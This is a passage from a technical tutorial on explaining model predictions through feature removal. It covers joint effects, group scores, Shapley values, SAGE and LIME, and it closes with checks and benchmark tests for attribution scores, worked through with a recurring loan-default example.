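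Reporting it separately preserves more information, but it works only if the analyst thinks to score the pair. For images, Blücher and colleagues pick the regions with the highest scores and then look for their partners. Someone who did this for the OR function at (1, 1) would pick neither input. A ranking over the whole dataset would find them, because each input's average absolute score over the four instances is 1/4.

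Joint effects don't identify the rule that produced them. The AND function's shielded joint effects are the same as OR's, but with the signs reversed. Exclusive OR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, has shielded joint effects twice as large as OR's.

### Why class probabilities need logarithms

Independent pieces of evidence multiply a probability, so differences in probability suggest an interaction where there is none. Suppose a borrower with two warning signs has a predicted default probability of 0.8. Removing either sign lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. Each sign doubles the probability whether or not the lender knows about the other, so the joint effect should be zero, which it is only when effects are measured as differences in the logarithm of the probability.

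| Scale | Removing one sign | Removing both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Log-odds (base 2) | 2.58 | 4 | −1.17 |
| Log probability (bits) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Blücher and colleagues measure relevance in bits mainly for this reason, but it applies to one class at a time. In the same example, the probabilities of repayment are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the joint effect for that class is 1.17 bits.

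Non-interacting features are independent within each class but usually correlated overall. For example, two warning signs that are both more common among borrowers who default tend to appear together. This correlation adds a term to the joint effect. To remove this term, Blücher and colleagues draw two pairs of substitutes and swap their second members, so that the substitutes within each pair are independent. They state that the joint effect of non-interacting features is then zero.

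But swapping changes only the substitutes, not the classifier. In the earlier example, each of two signs appears in 80% of borrowers who default and 20% of those who repay. The prediction is 0.94 with both signs present, 0.72 with one removed and 0.50 with both removed. The main effects are 0.385 bits each, and removing both signs raises the loss by 0.913 bits, which leaves a joint effect of 0.142 bits with or without the swap. On the probability scale, the joint effect happens to be exactly zero here. A small joint effect in a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the model combines two features.

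### Which pairs to score

Each draw for a pair needs three model runs, to compute f(A′, b), f(a, B′) and f(A′, B′). Using the same draws in all three averages reduces the noise in their difference. With 200 draws, a pair takes 601 runs, including one for the original prediction. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of pairs scored, but a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, which would take about 261,000 runs. The identity extends to three or more features, with a term for every subset, and the analyst can stop at any size.

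*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) explains a single instance by scoring every feature and every pair of features, subtracting the two single contributions from each pair's contribution, and ranking the single and pair effects in one list.

When there are many features, examining only selected pairs takes less computation than examining every pair. Blücher and colleagues did this with health records of 14,407 people and a random forest that predicted the risk of death from 79 features. They ranked the features by average absolute score and examined the ten pairs among the top five. Age interacted most clearly with blood pressure and with sex.

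A plot of the scores for a single feature can also reveal that it interacts with another. In one simulation, the outcome included the terms 3b + 2|b| when a was positive and 3b − 2|b| when a was negative. The scores of b, plotted against b, formed two separate branches. Such branches show that the feature's effect depends on something else, and colouring the points by each of the other features can show which feature is involved.

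In photographs of birds, the joint effects were largest between the regions with the highest individual scores and usually small between randomly chosen regions. This supports starting from the high-scoring regions, but Blücher and colleagues show only five photographs, and the approach fails for the OR function.

### Overlap and interaction can cancel

The gap between a joint score and the sum of the single scores is not a reliable measure of the amount of overlap or interaction, as three examples in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* show. The examples use average scores under squared loss for a model that has learned the true rule. The outcome is a student's exam points, and x1 and x2 are yes/no features, such as having done the homework, each "yes" for half the students. The table gives the average scores calculated from the published figures.

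| Rule for the points | Students with x1 = x2 | Removing x1 | Removing x2 | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x1 + 4x2 | 75% | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4x1 + 2x2 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 8 × (x1 OR x2) − 1 | 75% | 6 | 6 | 15 |

With the rule 4x1 + 4x2, the features overlap but don't interact, and the joint score is twice the sum of the single scores. With 4x1 + 2x2, the features don't interact either, but the joint score is less than the sum. In this second rule, x2 is attending a review session, which students who did the homework tend to skip, so attendance doesn't help predict a student's points unless we also know whether they did the homework. The OR rule has the same correlation as the first rule, but its interaction narrows the gap between the joint score and the sum from 6 to 3.

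The effects of overlap and interaction can also cancel exactly. In the paper's example, two continuous features have a correlation of 0.5 and interact strongly. Each feature alone explains half the variance of the outcome, and together they explain all of it. Two independent features whose effects simply add up would give the same figures, so a gap of zero doesn't rule out overlap or interaction.

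The paper separates the two by fitting a model that adds one function of the first group to one function of the second, with no terms that combine the groups. Whatever the full model predicts beyond this is pure interaction. The method needs three extra model fits regardless of group size, but it describes the whole dataset rather than a single instance.

### LUCID for groups, and the bicycle data

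Wang and colleagues extend LUCID to groups by drawing substitute values for all the features in a group together, given the features outside it. The rest of the definition stays the same, and the score still splits into dispersion and displacement. For the borrower with a missed payment and high debt, the squared-loss scores are 0.018 for the payment record, 0.032 for the debt and 0.281 for the two as a group.

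With squared loss, a group's score on a single instance can differ from the sum of its members' scores, even when the features neither overlap nor interact. Suppose a model outputs x1 + x2, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At (2, 2), each feature scores 5 and the pair scores 18, because both values push the prediction in the same direction. At (2, −2), each feature still scores 5, but the pair scores only 2, less than either feature alone, because the two values offset each other. These differences cancel in the average over all instances, where each feature scores 2 and the pair scores 4.

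Wang and colleagues applied group LUCID to a model of hourly bicycle rentals, using 8,645 records from 2011. They treated three of the model's five features, temperature, humidity and season, as a weather group. Overnight, the group's score and the sum of its members' scores were both small. During the day, the group's score was substantially higher than the sum, especially in the evening rush hour. Each hour's scores are averages over many records, so the complication just described should largely cancel out.

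Temperature and season account for most of the gap. When the analyst removes only the temperature of a July afternoon, the season is still summer, so the sampler draws other warm temperatures and the prediction changes little. When the analyst removes only the season, the temperature rules out most of the alternatives. Removing both lets the sampler draw a cold winter afternoon. The temperature–season pair had about the same gap as the whole weather group, while the two pairs that included humidity had much smaller gaps. Those two pairs left either season or temperature in place, which still restricted the other. An interaction between temperature and season in the model could also contribute to the gap, and the comparison doesn't separate it from the overlap.

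### Forming groups

Columns that together record a single fact should be removed as a group. If a table stores the season as four yes/no columns, replacing only one of them can produce a row that falls in two seasons or in none. Each group should also be one that means something to the reader, such as "weather" or "credit history".

For less obvious cases, Wang and colleagues suggest two measures, both averaged over the group's members. Outside predictability is the share of a member's variance that the features outside the group explain. Within-group predictability is the share of the remaining variance that the other members explain. In the loan example, no features lie outside the group, so outside predictability is zero. Knowing the debt reduces the variance of the missed-payment feature from 0.25 to 0.16, and knowing the missed-payment feature does the same for debt, so within-group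 predictability is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

| Group in the bicycle data | Outside predictability | Within-group predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Season and temperature | 0.198 | 0.450 |
| Temperature and humidity | 0.482 | 0.190 |
| Humidity and season | 0.298 | 0.054 |
| All three | 0.095 | 0.410 |

A good candidate group is hard to predict from the features outside it, but its members predict one another well, like the season–temperature pair and the full weather group. If outside predictability is high, the remaining features still supply much of the group's information, so its score will be low, as a single feature's is when other features can stand in for it. If within-group predictability is low, the members share little information, and a joint score adds little about overlap. These measures can't detect interaction, since the two inputs of the OR function interact but score zero on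 both.

The replacement values for a group must be drawn jointly. With marginal replacement, this means copying them all from the same other instance. Sampling each feature separately would bring back impossible combinations within the group. Larger groups also need a better sampler, because it must fill in more values from fewer known ones. Blücher and colleagues consider it still very difficult to replace a large fraction of the inputs realistically.

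### Reading a score near zero

When a conditional score is close to zero, the analyst should first check how well the other features predict the feature. In the bicycle data, temperature was highly predictable, while the hour and the working-day feature were not. A low score for a highly predictable feature gives little evidence about whether the model uses it. If the feature is hard to predict, a low score usually means that the model responds weakly to it for that instance. Wang and colleagues point out that one strong correlation with another feature establishes predictability, but weak correlations don't rule it out, because several features together may predict a feature that none predicts alone. Checking predictability also misses dependence that affects only a feature's spread, as in their unequal-variance design.

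The next step is to remove the feature together with the ones that predict it best. A large joint score shows that the model relies on information they share, or on some combination of them. Blücher and colleagues consider it an advantage that the single scores of two features fall to zero as the features become perfectly correlated, because any remaining score must come from the model's use of that feature. This is a good reason to trust a high score, but a low score isn't evidence that the feature is unimportant.

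Finally, the analyst should try removing the feature together with others that don't predict it, since either of two independent features may be enough for the same prediction. Testing pairs can still miss an effect that appears only when a larger group is removed. For an OR function with three inputs, all equal to 1, removing any one or two inputs gives a score of zero, and the prediction falls, by 1/8, only when all three are removed.

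## How the scores compare with Shapley values and LIME

A score computed by removing one feature at a time measures what that feature adds when all the others are known. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages what the feature adds to every combination of the others. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for altered versions of the instance.

### Dividing a total among the features

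Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In feature attribution the players are the features, and a function v(S) gives the worth of each coalition S of known features. When explaining the loss, v(S) can be the fall in loss as the lender goes from knowing no features to knowing those in S. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

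φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. If the lender learns the features one at a time in random order, the weight w(S) is the probability that the features learned before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore feature i's average contribution over all possible orders.

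It is the only rule that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of all the features together minus the worth of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two functions.

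Single-feature removal keeps only the term of the Shapley sum in which all the other features are known. Covert and colleagues point out that it still has symmetry, the dummy property and additivity, and lacks only efficiency. The table shows how several rules weight the contribution of feature A in a model with features A, B and C.

| Rule | Nothing else known | Only B known | Only C known | B and C known |
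|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature on its own | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf value weights every coalition of features equally, so its scores don't generally add up to the total. In a model with 30 features, the change from removing one feature while keeping the rest has only 1/30 of the weight in that feature's Shapley value.

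All four rules agree if a feature adds the same amount to every coalition. This is true for the predictions of a linear model with independent features, where each feature contributes its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, whichever other features are known.

### The loan example

For the borrower with a missed payment and high debt who defaulted, conditional replacement gives these expected predictions and losses:

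| What the lender knows | Expected prediction | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.9714 |
| Missed payment | 0.82 | 0.2863 |
| High debt | 0.84 | 0.2515 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.1520 |

The lender can learn the two features in two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it cuts the loss by 0.9714 − 0.2863 = 0.6851 bits, and the debt then cuts it by another 0.1343. If the debt comes first, it cuts the loss by 0.7199 bits, and the missed payment by another 0.0995. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

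missed payment: (0.6851 + 0.0995) / 2 = 0.392 bits

high debt: (0.7199 + 0.1343) / 2 = 0.427 bits.

The Shapley values add up to 0.819 bits, the full difference in loss between knowing neither feature and knowing both. The single-removal scores of 0.100 and 0.134 bits add up to only 0.234 bits.

With marginal replacement, the Shapley values are 0.360 and 0.459 bits. The type of replacement changes how the method divides the total between the features, but not the total itself. Removing every feature at once means substituting whole records from other borrowers, so the starting prediction is 0.51 with either type.

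### What the total buys and what it hides

Because the total is fixed, the lender can describe the result in shares. The two features together cut the loss by 0.819 bits, of which the missed payment accounts for 48% and the debt for 52%. Removing one feature at a time leaves 0.585 bits of this reduction unassigned.

The Shapley value of 0.392 bits is the average of what the missed payment adds when the debt is unknown (0.685) and when it is known (0.100), so it isn't what the missed payment adds in either case. Many other pairs of numbers have the same average. If the two features were independent, and half of all borrowers still had each one, the missed payment's single-removal score would rise from 0.100 to 0.263 bits, because knowing about the debt would no longer help predict the missed payment. Its Shapley value would fall slightly, from 0.392 to 0.339. Someone who saw only the Shapley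 values would find little sign that the features overlap.

Shares also stop making sense when some values are negative. Suppose a borrower with high debt and a clean record defaulted. The clean record was misleading and has a Shapley value of −0.918 bits, while the debt has a value of 1.152 bits. The total is 0.234 bits, so the shares are −392% and 492%. For such a borrower, the lender should report the values in bits.

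### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example with two normal features, the model outputs x1, and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9. To explain the prediction itself, let v(S) be the expected output given the features in S. At the instance (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when nothing is known, 1 when x1 is known, 0.9 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are

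x1: [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.9)] / 2 = 0.55

x2: [(0.9 − 0) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.45.

The prediction of 1 is split almost equally between x1 and x2, though the model does not use x2. At (1, −1) the output is again 1, but x1 gets 1.45 and x2 gets −0.45, as if x2 had lowered the prediction. Single-feature removal gives x2 a score of zero at both instances, whether the replacement is marginal or conditional.

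Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the dummy property, although it seems to. The property concerns the function v, and x2 changes v because learning x2 changes the output we should expect. People tend to assume that the dummy property also guarantees a value of zero for any feature the model ignores, but that is a different property, and it fails here.

The defence of the 0.45 is that x2 is informative about the output. Someone who knows only that x2 = 1 should expect an output of 0.9 instead of 0, and the Shapley value gives x2 credit for that. In their paper on SAGE, Covert and colleagues say that credit for unused features may be desirable in some cases. A plausible example is a lender who has left a protected attribute out of a model and wants to know whether the model's outputs still vary with it. Conditional Shapley values can reveal such an association, unlike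 single-feature removal.

The defence is sound only if readers take the score as a measure of information, not as a list of the inputs that the model used. A second model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would have Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.55 at (1, 1), close to those of the first model. With a correlation of 1, the two models would have identical values, so an engineer could not use them to tell which input caused a bad prediction.

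Marginal replacement removes the problem. It gives x1 a value of 1 and x2 a value of 0, because the expected output stays at 0 when only x2 is known. According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined its values with conditional replacement but used marginal replacement as an approximation. Two sets of "SHAP values" for the same model can therefore differ for an unused feature, so a reader needs to know which replacement the software used.

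### Shapley values for the loss

Most Shapley methods explain the prediction. Casalicchio and colleagues also defined a version for the loss, called Shapley feature importance, in the 2018 paper that introduced their local score. They illustrate it with a model whose error is 0.5 when it ignores every feature and 0.1 when it uses them all. Shapley feature importance divides the difference of 0.4 among the features. It is a global score that uses marginal replacement and the average of the losses. To estimate a feature's value, the analyst repeats four steps:

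1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest and all the features after it, moving their values together so that each substitute comes from one real record. Compute the average loss.
3. Restore the feature of interest, keep the later ones shuffled, and compute the average loss again.
4. Record the difference between the two losses.

The feature's importance is the average of these differences, with the sign chosen so that a fall in loss counts as positive. Casalicchio and colleagues keep the original model instead of refitting it for each subset of features, as earlier work did.

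One test of the score used an outcome equal to X1 + X2 + X3 + X1X2 plus noise, where the three features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a model has learned this rule and we use squared loss. Each of the four terms has a variance of 1, so replacing a term with an independent copy raises the expected loss by 2. Shuffling X1 affects both X1 and X1X2, so its permutation importance is 4. X2 also scores 4, and X3 scores 2. These add up to 10, but shuffling all three features raises the loss by only 8, because the permutation scores include the increase from X1X2 twice. The Shapley values split that increase equally between X1 and X2, so the three features score 3, 3 and 2.

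Casalicchio and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 10,000 cases and scored them on 500 test sets. For the models that could learn the product, the permutation importance of X1 and X2 was typically about twice that of X3, and the Shapley importance about 1.5 times, as the calculation predicts. A linear model without interactions gave all three features equal importance. Scores from removing one feature at a time can therefore add up to more than the total when features interact, and to less when features overlap, as the borrower's features do.

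Unlike Shapley feature importance, SAGE (Covert and colleagues, 2020) averages the predictions before computing the loss, and its definition uses conditional replacement. For an optimal model under log loss, each contribution is then the conditional mutual information defined earlier. In the loan data, a borrower's payment record provides 0.299 bits about default on its own and 0.085 bits when the debt is already known. Its SAGE value is the average of these, 0.192 bits. The debt's SAGE value is 0.236 bits. Before rounding, the two values add up to 0.427 bits, which is all the information the features provide about default.

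By additivity, each SAGE value is also the average of Shapley values computed separately for every instance. The calculation for the borrower above is one of these, and *Explaining by Removing* lists the per-instance method as LossSHAP. The SAGE algorithm avoids explaining every instance by repeatedly picking a random instance and a random order, revealing the features one by one, and recording how much the loss falls at each step. Covert and colleagues found this much faster than averaging full local explanations. They also prove that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so the software can stop once the largest standard error is, for example, below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

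### Monitoring a model after deployment

Per-instance loss values are useful for monitoring a model in use, because they can be used to trace a rise in the loss to particular features. Suppose a software update swaps clean records and missed payments in the lender's payment field. The average loss over new borrowers rises from 0.572 to 1.034 bits. The lender can tell from this that something is wrong, but not where. The average Shapley value of the payment record, computed with the replacement distribution from before the update, falls from 0.192 to −0.688 bits, which means the record now makes predictions worse.

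The debt's average value also changes, from 0.236 to 0.654 bits, though the debt field itself has not. Debt now contributes more because it partly corrects the misleading payment record. A lender who investigated every feature with a changed score would waste time on debt, so it is best to start with the features whose scores have turned negative. Single-feature removal reveals the same problem with fewer model runs, since the payment record's average score falls from 0.085 to −0.377 bits.

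Both methods need the true outcomes, and a lender may wait months to learn who has defaulted.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the instance, each with a random subset of its features removed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, usually higher for copies that are more like the original.
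4. Fit an additive formula, with one coefficient per feature, that predicts the model's outputs from which features are still present. The coefficients are the scores.

In the notation of Covert and colleagues, LIME chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ π(S) × (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S))² + penalty.

The outer sum runs over the coalitions S, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The weight of coalition S is π(S), and u(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The penalty usually shrinks small coefficients to zero so that the explanation includes only a few features.

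Without the penalty, LIME can reproduce any of the rules in the earlier table if the weights are chosen suitably. If only the full set and the sets with one feature missing have nonzero weight, the coefficients are exactly the single-removal scores. Equal weights give the Banzhaf values. A particular weighting that favours very small and very large sets gives the Shapley values, which is how KernelSHAP estimates them.

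The equal-weight fit to the borrower's loss reductions again gives coefficients of 0.392 and 0.427 bits, because the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same when there are only two features. But the fitted formula is off by 0.146 bits on the worth of each of the four coalitions, because no additive formula can express the overlap between debt and missed payments.

LIME's flexibility makes its scores harder to interpret. The user chooses the weights, the penalty and the way of removing features, so two analysts with different settings can get different scores from the same model. The copies are random, so the same settings can also give slightly different scores on a second run.

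### A feature that is switched off

Wang and colleagues tested how these methods score a feature that has no effect on the model's output for an instance. In their design with three independent normal features, the model outputs x1 if x3 is positive and x2 if not, so x1 is inactive on half the instances. On those instances, their own score, LUCID, is exactly zero for x1, as is any other score that replaces x1 while keeping x2 and x3 fixed. LIME, SHAP, SHAP with conditional replacement and the local version of leave-one-covariate-out all gave x1 nonzero scores there.

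The instance x1 = 2, x2 = 1, x3 = −1 shows where the Shapley credit comes from. Here the model outputs 1 without using x1.

| Already known | Expected output | Expected output once x1 is known | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

While x3 is unknown, the model has an even chance of outputting x1, so learning that x1 = 2 raises the expected output by 1. The Shapley value of x1 is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5, half the size of the prediction. The values for x2 and x3 are 0.75 and −0.25. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same numbers, and a more accurate sampler wouldn't help.

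LIME goes wrong because it fits one linear formula to copies on both sides of x3 = 0. The output depends on x1 in the copies where x3 is positive, so LIME gives x1 a nonzero coefficient. The leave-one-covariate-out score is wrong because of errors in the refitted model.

The Shapley value of 0.5 correctly describes the average effect of learning x1 for someone who may not yet know x3. Wang and colleagues judge every method by whether x1 matters when the other features keep their actual values, which LUCID measures by definition. But many users of local explanations want to know the same thing. If a patient asks whether a different test result would have changed the prediction, the correct answer in this case is no, but a score of 0.5 suggests that it would have.

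### What each method costs

Single-feature removal needs one coalition per feature, while an exact Shapley value needs all 2ᵈ coalitions of the d features. The table gives the approximate number of model runs each method needs to explain one instance with 30 features.

| Method | Settings | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 1,000 substitutes per feature | 30,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,000 substitutes per coalition | 1.07 trillion |
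| Sampled Shapley values, loss of the average | 1,000 orders, 1,000 substitutes per coalition | 29 million |
| Sampled Shapley values, prediction or average of the losses | 1,000 orders, one substitute record per order | 30,000 |
| LIME | 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 |

Sampled Shapley values need no more model runs than single-feature removal if the analyst uses one substitute record per feature order. The analyst picks another borrower's record at random and overwrites its features with the instance's values one at a time, in random order, running the model after each change. The change in the output at each step is an unbiased estimate of that feature's contribution under marginal replacement. The same method works for the average of the losses but not for the loss of the average, which requires a good estimate of the averaged prediction for every coalition before computing the loss.

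Sampling orders at random adds noise even if every contribution is exact. The missed payment contributes either 0.685 or 0.100 bits, depending on the order, so after 1,000 orders its estimated Shapley value has a 95% interval of about ±0.018 bits. Shapley values can be computed faster for some models. For tree-based models, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute them in a time that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

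Shapley values take the most computation with conditional replacement, because 1,000 random orders can produce tens of thousands of different coalitions, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Tabular foundation models reduce the work for each coalition but not the number of coalitions.

### Matching the method to the question

Single-feature removal suits questions about one feature when the other features stay fixed, such as whether a blood test added any information to a patient's other results.

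Shapley values are better when someone has to account for the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction. A lender who must tell an applicant how each entry on the form contributed to the predicted risk could use Shapley values with marginal replacement, which assign zero to entries the model ignores. SAGE with conditional replacement is a better choice for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, including information that several measurements share.

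LIME is useful for a quick look at a model that is slow to run, especially when the analyst wants an explanation with only a few features. It is a poor choice when the model has sharp thresholds near the instance. The coefficients mean little if the fitted formula doesn't closely reproduce the model's outputs, so the analyst should check the fit.

An analyst who computes Shapley values by sampling feature orders can report what a feature contributes when it comes first and when it comes last, as well as the average. For the missed payment, these contributions are 0.685 and 0.100 bits, and the Shapley value is 0.392 bits. Reporting all three shows the overlap with debt.

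## Checking a score and reporting it

Software for computing importance scores returns a number for every feature, even if it is wrong. The model, the code, the random draws and the sampler can each introduce an error, and no single check catches all of them. The order of the checks matters because an error at an early stage makes later results hard to interpret.

### Six checks

The analyst should first compare average scores on training data and on held-out data, because a large gap between them is a sign of overfitting. Suppose a developer adds a column of random numbers to the loan data, and a flexible model partly memorises it. The column then looks important on the training data. On held-out data, its average score differs from zero only by chance if the analyst averages the losses, and is usually below zero if the analyst averages the predictions first. This check needs a label reference,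 because with a prediction reference the column scores above zero on both datasets simply for changing the predictions.

The next step is to check the model's calibration, because a score in bits means little if the probabilities are wrong. Among 40 held-out borrowers with a predicted default probability of 0.9, 33 to 39 defaults would be consistent with good calibration. If only 25 default, the model is overconfident, and the analyst should recalibrate it before interpreting any score as information.

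An analyst can test the code by wrapping the model in a function that accepts one extra column and ignores it, then scoring that column. Single-feature removal must give exactly zero for every instance, whatever the loss, the sampler or the number of draws. Any other result means that something else changed between the two model runs. A common cause is a neural network that still switches off random units when it predicts, as it did in training. Because the ignored column's scores are all zero, this test can't detect whether the code has assigned scores to the wrong instances. The AND gate can be used to check for that error, since its first feature must score zero where the second feature is below its threshold and above zero elsewhere.

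The analyst can see the sampling noise by repeating the calculation with different random seeds. For the borrower who defaulted with a missed payment and high debt, the average loss with conditional replacement is 0.117 bits, and its standard error with M = 25 draws is 0.047 bits. Quadrupling M should halve the spread between seeds. If it doesn't, the randomness comes from elsewhere, such as a sampler that the software refits each time. Rankings often settle before the scores do. In a test of GRAIL, Menadjiev and colleagues found that 128 random feature orders gave nearly the same ranking of regions as their longest run, with a correlation of 0.98, while the noise was still about 14% of the average score.

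Repeating seeds doesn't reveal bias, which affects every run in the same direction. The borrower's displacement is 0.0036, but with ten draws the estimate averages 0.0050, because the variance of the averaged prediction adds to the squared difference. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves with averages a and b. Instead of squaring one difference, the software multiplies two:

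(p − a) × (p − b).

The halves are independent, so the expected product is exactly (p − μ)², where p is the original prediction and μ is the true average. A single estimate can be negative by chance. The analyst should keep negative estimates when averaging over instances, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back.

To detect errors in the sampler, the analyst should recompute the score with a second sampler that makes different assumptions. In the unequal-variance example, pooled residuals and a Gaussian copula give the same wrong scores because neither lets the spread of x1 depend on x2. A tree-based sampler that models this dependence would give different scores and expose the problem.

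The last check is a simulated case with a known answer. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9 and a model that outputs the first, the score at (1, 1) under squared loss with a prediction reference should be 2 with marginal replacement and 0.20 with conditional replacement. If a program returns 2 for conditional replacement, it is not using the other feature. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a way to create a known answer with a real model, in which researchers plant in the training data a word that reveals the class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check that the word's score ranks near the top. Comparing scores with the words that people consider important is not a substitute, because the model may rely on different words.

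### Deletion and insertion tests

When the correct attribution is unknown, researchers usually test explanations by deletion. They remove features from the instance, most important first, and plot the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

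Both tests need a rule for removing a feature, and the choice of rule can affect which method scores best. Take a model that outputs 3x1 + x2, and the instance (1, 4). Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 4, so a deletion test with zeros gives higher scores to methods that rank x2 first. Adding random noise to x1 changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to x2, so a test with noise gives higher scores to methods that rank x1 first. Occlusion with zeros therefore scores higher on the first test and a method based on the model's slopes scores higher on the second, though both describe the model correctly.

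In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. They also used deletion to rank more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed greatly with the removal rule. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so methods scored well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again.

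A single-feature removal score is the result of the first step in a deletion test, so the method and the test overlap especially closely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that zeroing features should in theory give the upper bound on tests that measure the change in probability. The paper therefore measures how often the predicted class flips, which may reduce this advantage. The bound is certain only for the first deletion, because later steps remove several features together and single-removal scores don't measure their joint effect.

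*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares 40 versions of the deletion test, built from five replacement methods, four sizes of image region and two classifiers. The 40 tests produced 17 different rankings of the same explanation methods. Removing the least important regions first, which should keep the output high for as long as possible, produced 23 different rankings. A researcher could therefore promote a method by choosing a test that favours it.

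Their remedy is to run the test in both directions and subtract one area from the other. A random ranking then scores zero under any removal rule, and the number of different rankings fell to seven. Picard and colleagues tried the same measure with more methods and more removal rules, and found that it didn't fully solve the problem.

The table shows some of Blücher and colleagues' results on this two-way measure, from a test that fills each removed region using the surrounding pixels.

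| Explanation method | How it removes regions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Same as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | Average colour | 0.40 |
| PredDiff (single removal) | Same as the test | 0.33 |
| Each region added alone to an otherwise empty image | Same as the test | 0.25 |

The Shapley values did 0.07 better when they used the test's removal rule, but they did better than the single-removal scores even without it. This doesn't make the single-removal scores wrong, because the test removes regions cumulatively, while PredDiff removes one region from an intact image.

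*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises importance maps directly for the areas under the two curves, and evaluates them with two kinds of perturbation because the choice affects the results. A high score on a test is not independent evidence for a method that was optimised on it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a large insertion area shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along one sequence of altered images. A comparison of methods should therefore include a removal rule that none of them uses, as well as a random ranking.

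### What retraining changes

In a deletion test, the output may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data rather than because it has lost information. Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids this ambiguity by deleting the top-ranked features from every instance, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Surprisingly, many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings in this test.

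Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this to information that survives the deletions. A new model can learn from redundant features that the original ignored. Features with negative scores also survive, and they can reveal the outcome. For example, suppose two borrowers each have a missed payment and low debt, but one defaulted and the other repaid. With a label reference, the missed payment ranks first for the borrower who defaulted, and the low debt ranks first for the one who repaid. Deleting the top feature leaves only "low debt" on the first record and only "missed payment" on the second. A new model could then predict both outcomes perfectly, so a correct ranking would fail the test.

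Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores deals with signs but not with redundancy. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, delete the rest, and measure how well a model still performs. In one of their examples, with 90% of the pixels deleted, keeping the top-ranked pixels gave an accuracy over 20% higher than keeping the lowest-ranked ones. To save time and stay closer to the model being explained, they also suggest adjusting only its final layer instead of training a new model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster.

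The order in which features are removed still matters after retraining. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that some methods do well when the most relevant features are removed first and badly when the least relevant are. Retraining tests evaluate a ranking method over a whole dataset, and as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes, they don't directly assess the explanation of a specific instance. A lender can therefore use them to help choose a method, but not to confirm one borrower's score.

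### Small changes to the instance or the model

If two borrowers are almost identical, we might expect their scores to be almost identical too. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out when this holds for scores that measure changes in the prediction. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. With a fixed value or marginal replacement, the scores of all d features, taken together as a vector, then satisfy

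change in scores ≤ 2√d × L × change in the instance.

The same bound holds for single-feature removal, Shapley values and Banzhaf values. With conditional replacement, L becomes L + 2BT, where B is the largest absolute output and T is an upper bound on how fast the conditional distribution changes with the known features. The 2BT term can be large when features are strongly correlated.

For example, if the model outputs x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, the conditional average of the output at (1, 1) is 0.9, so removing x1 changes the prediction by 0.1. If x2 rises to 1.1, the prediction stays at 1 but the conditional average rises to 0.99, so the change shrinks to 0.01. With marginal replacement, the change is 1 in both cases.

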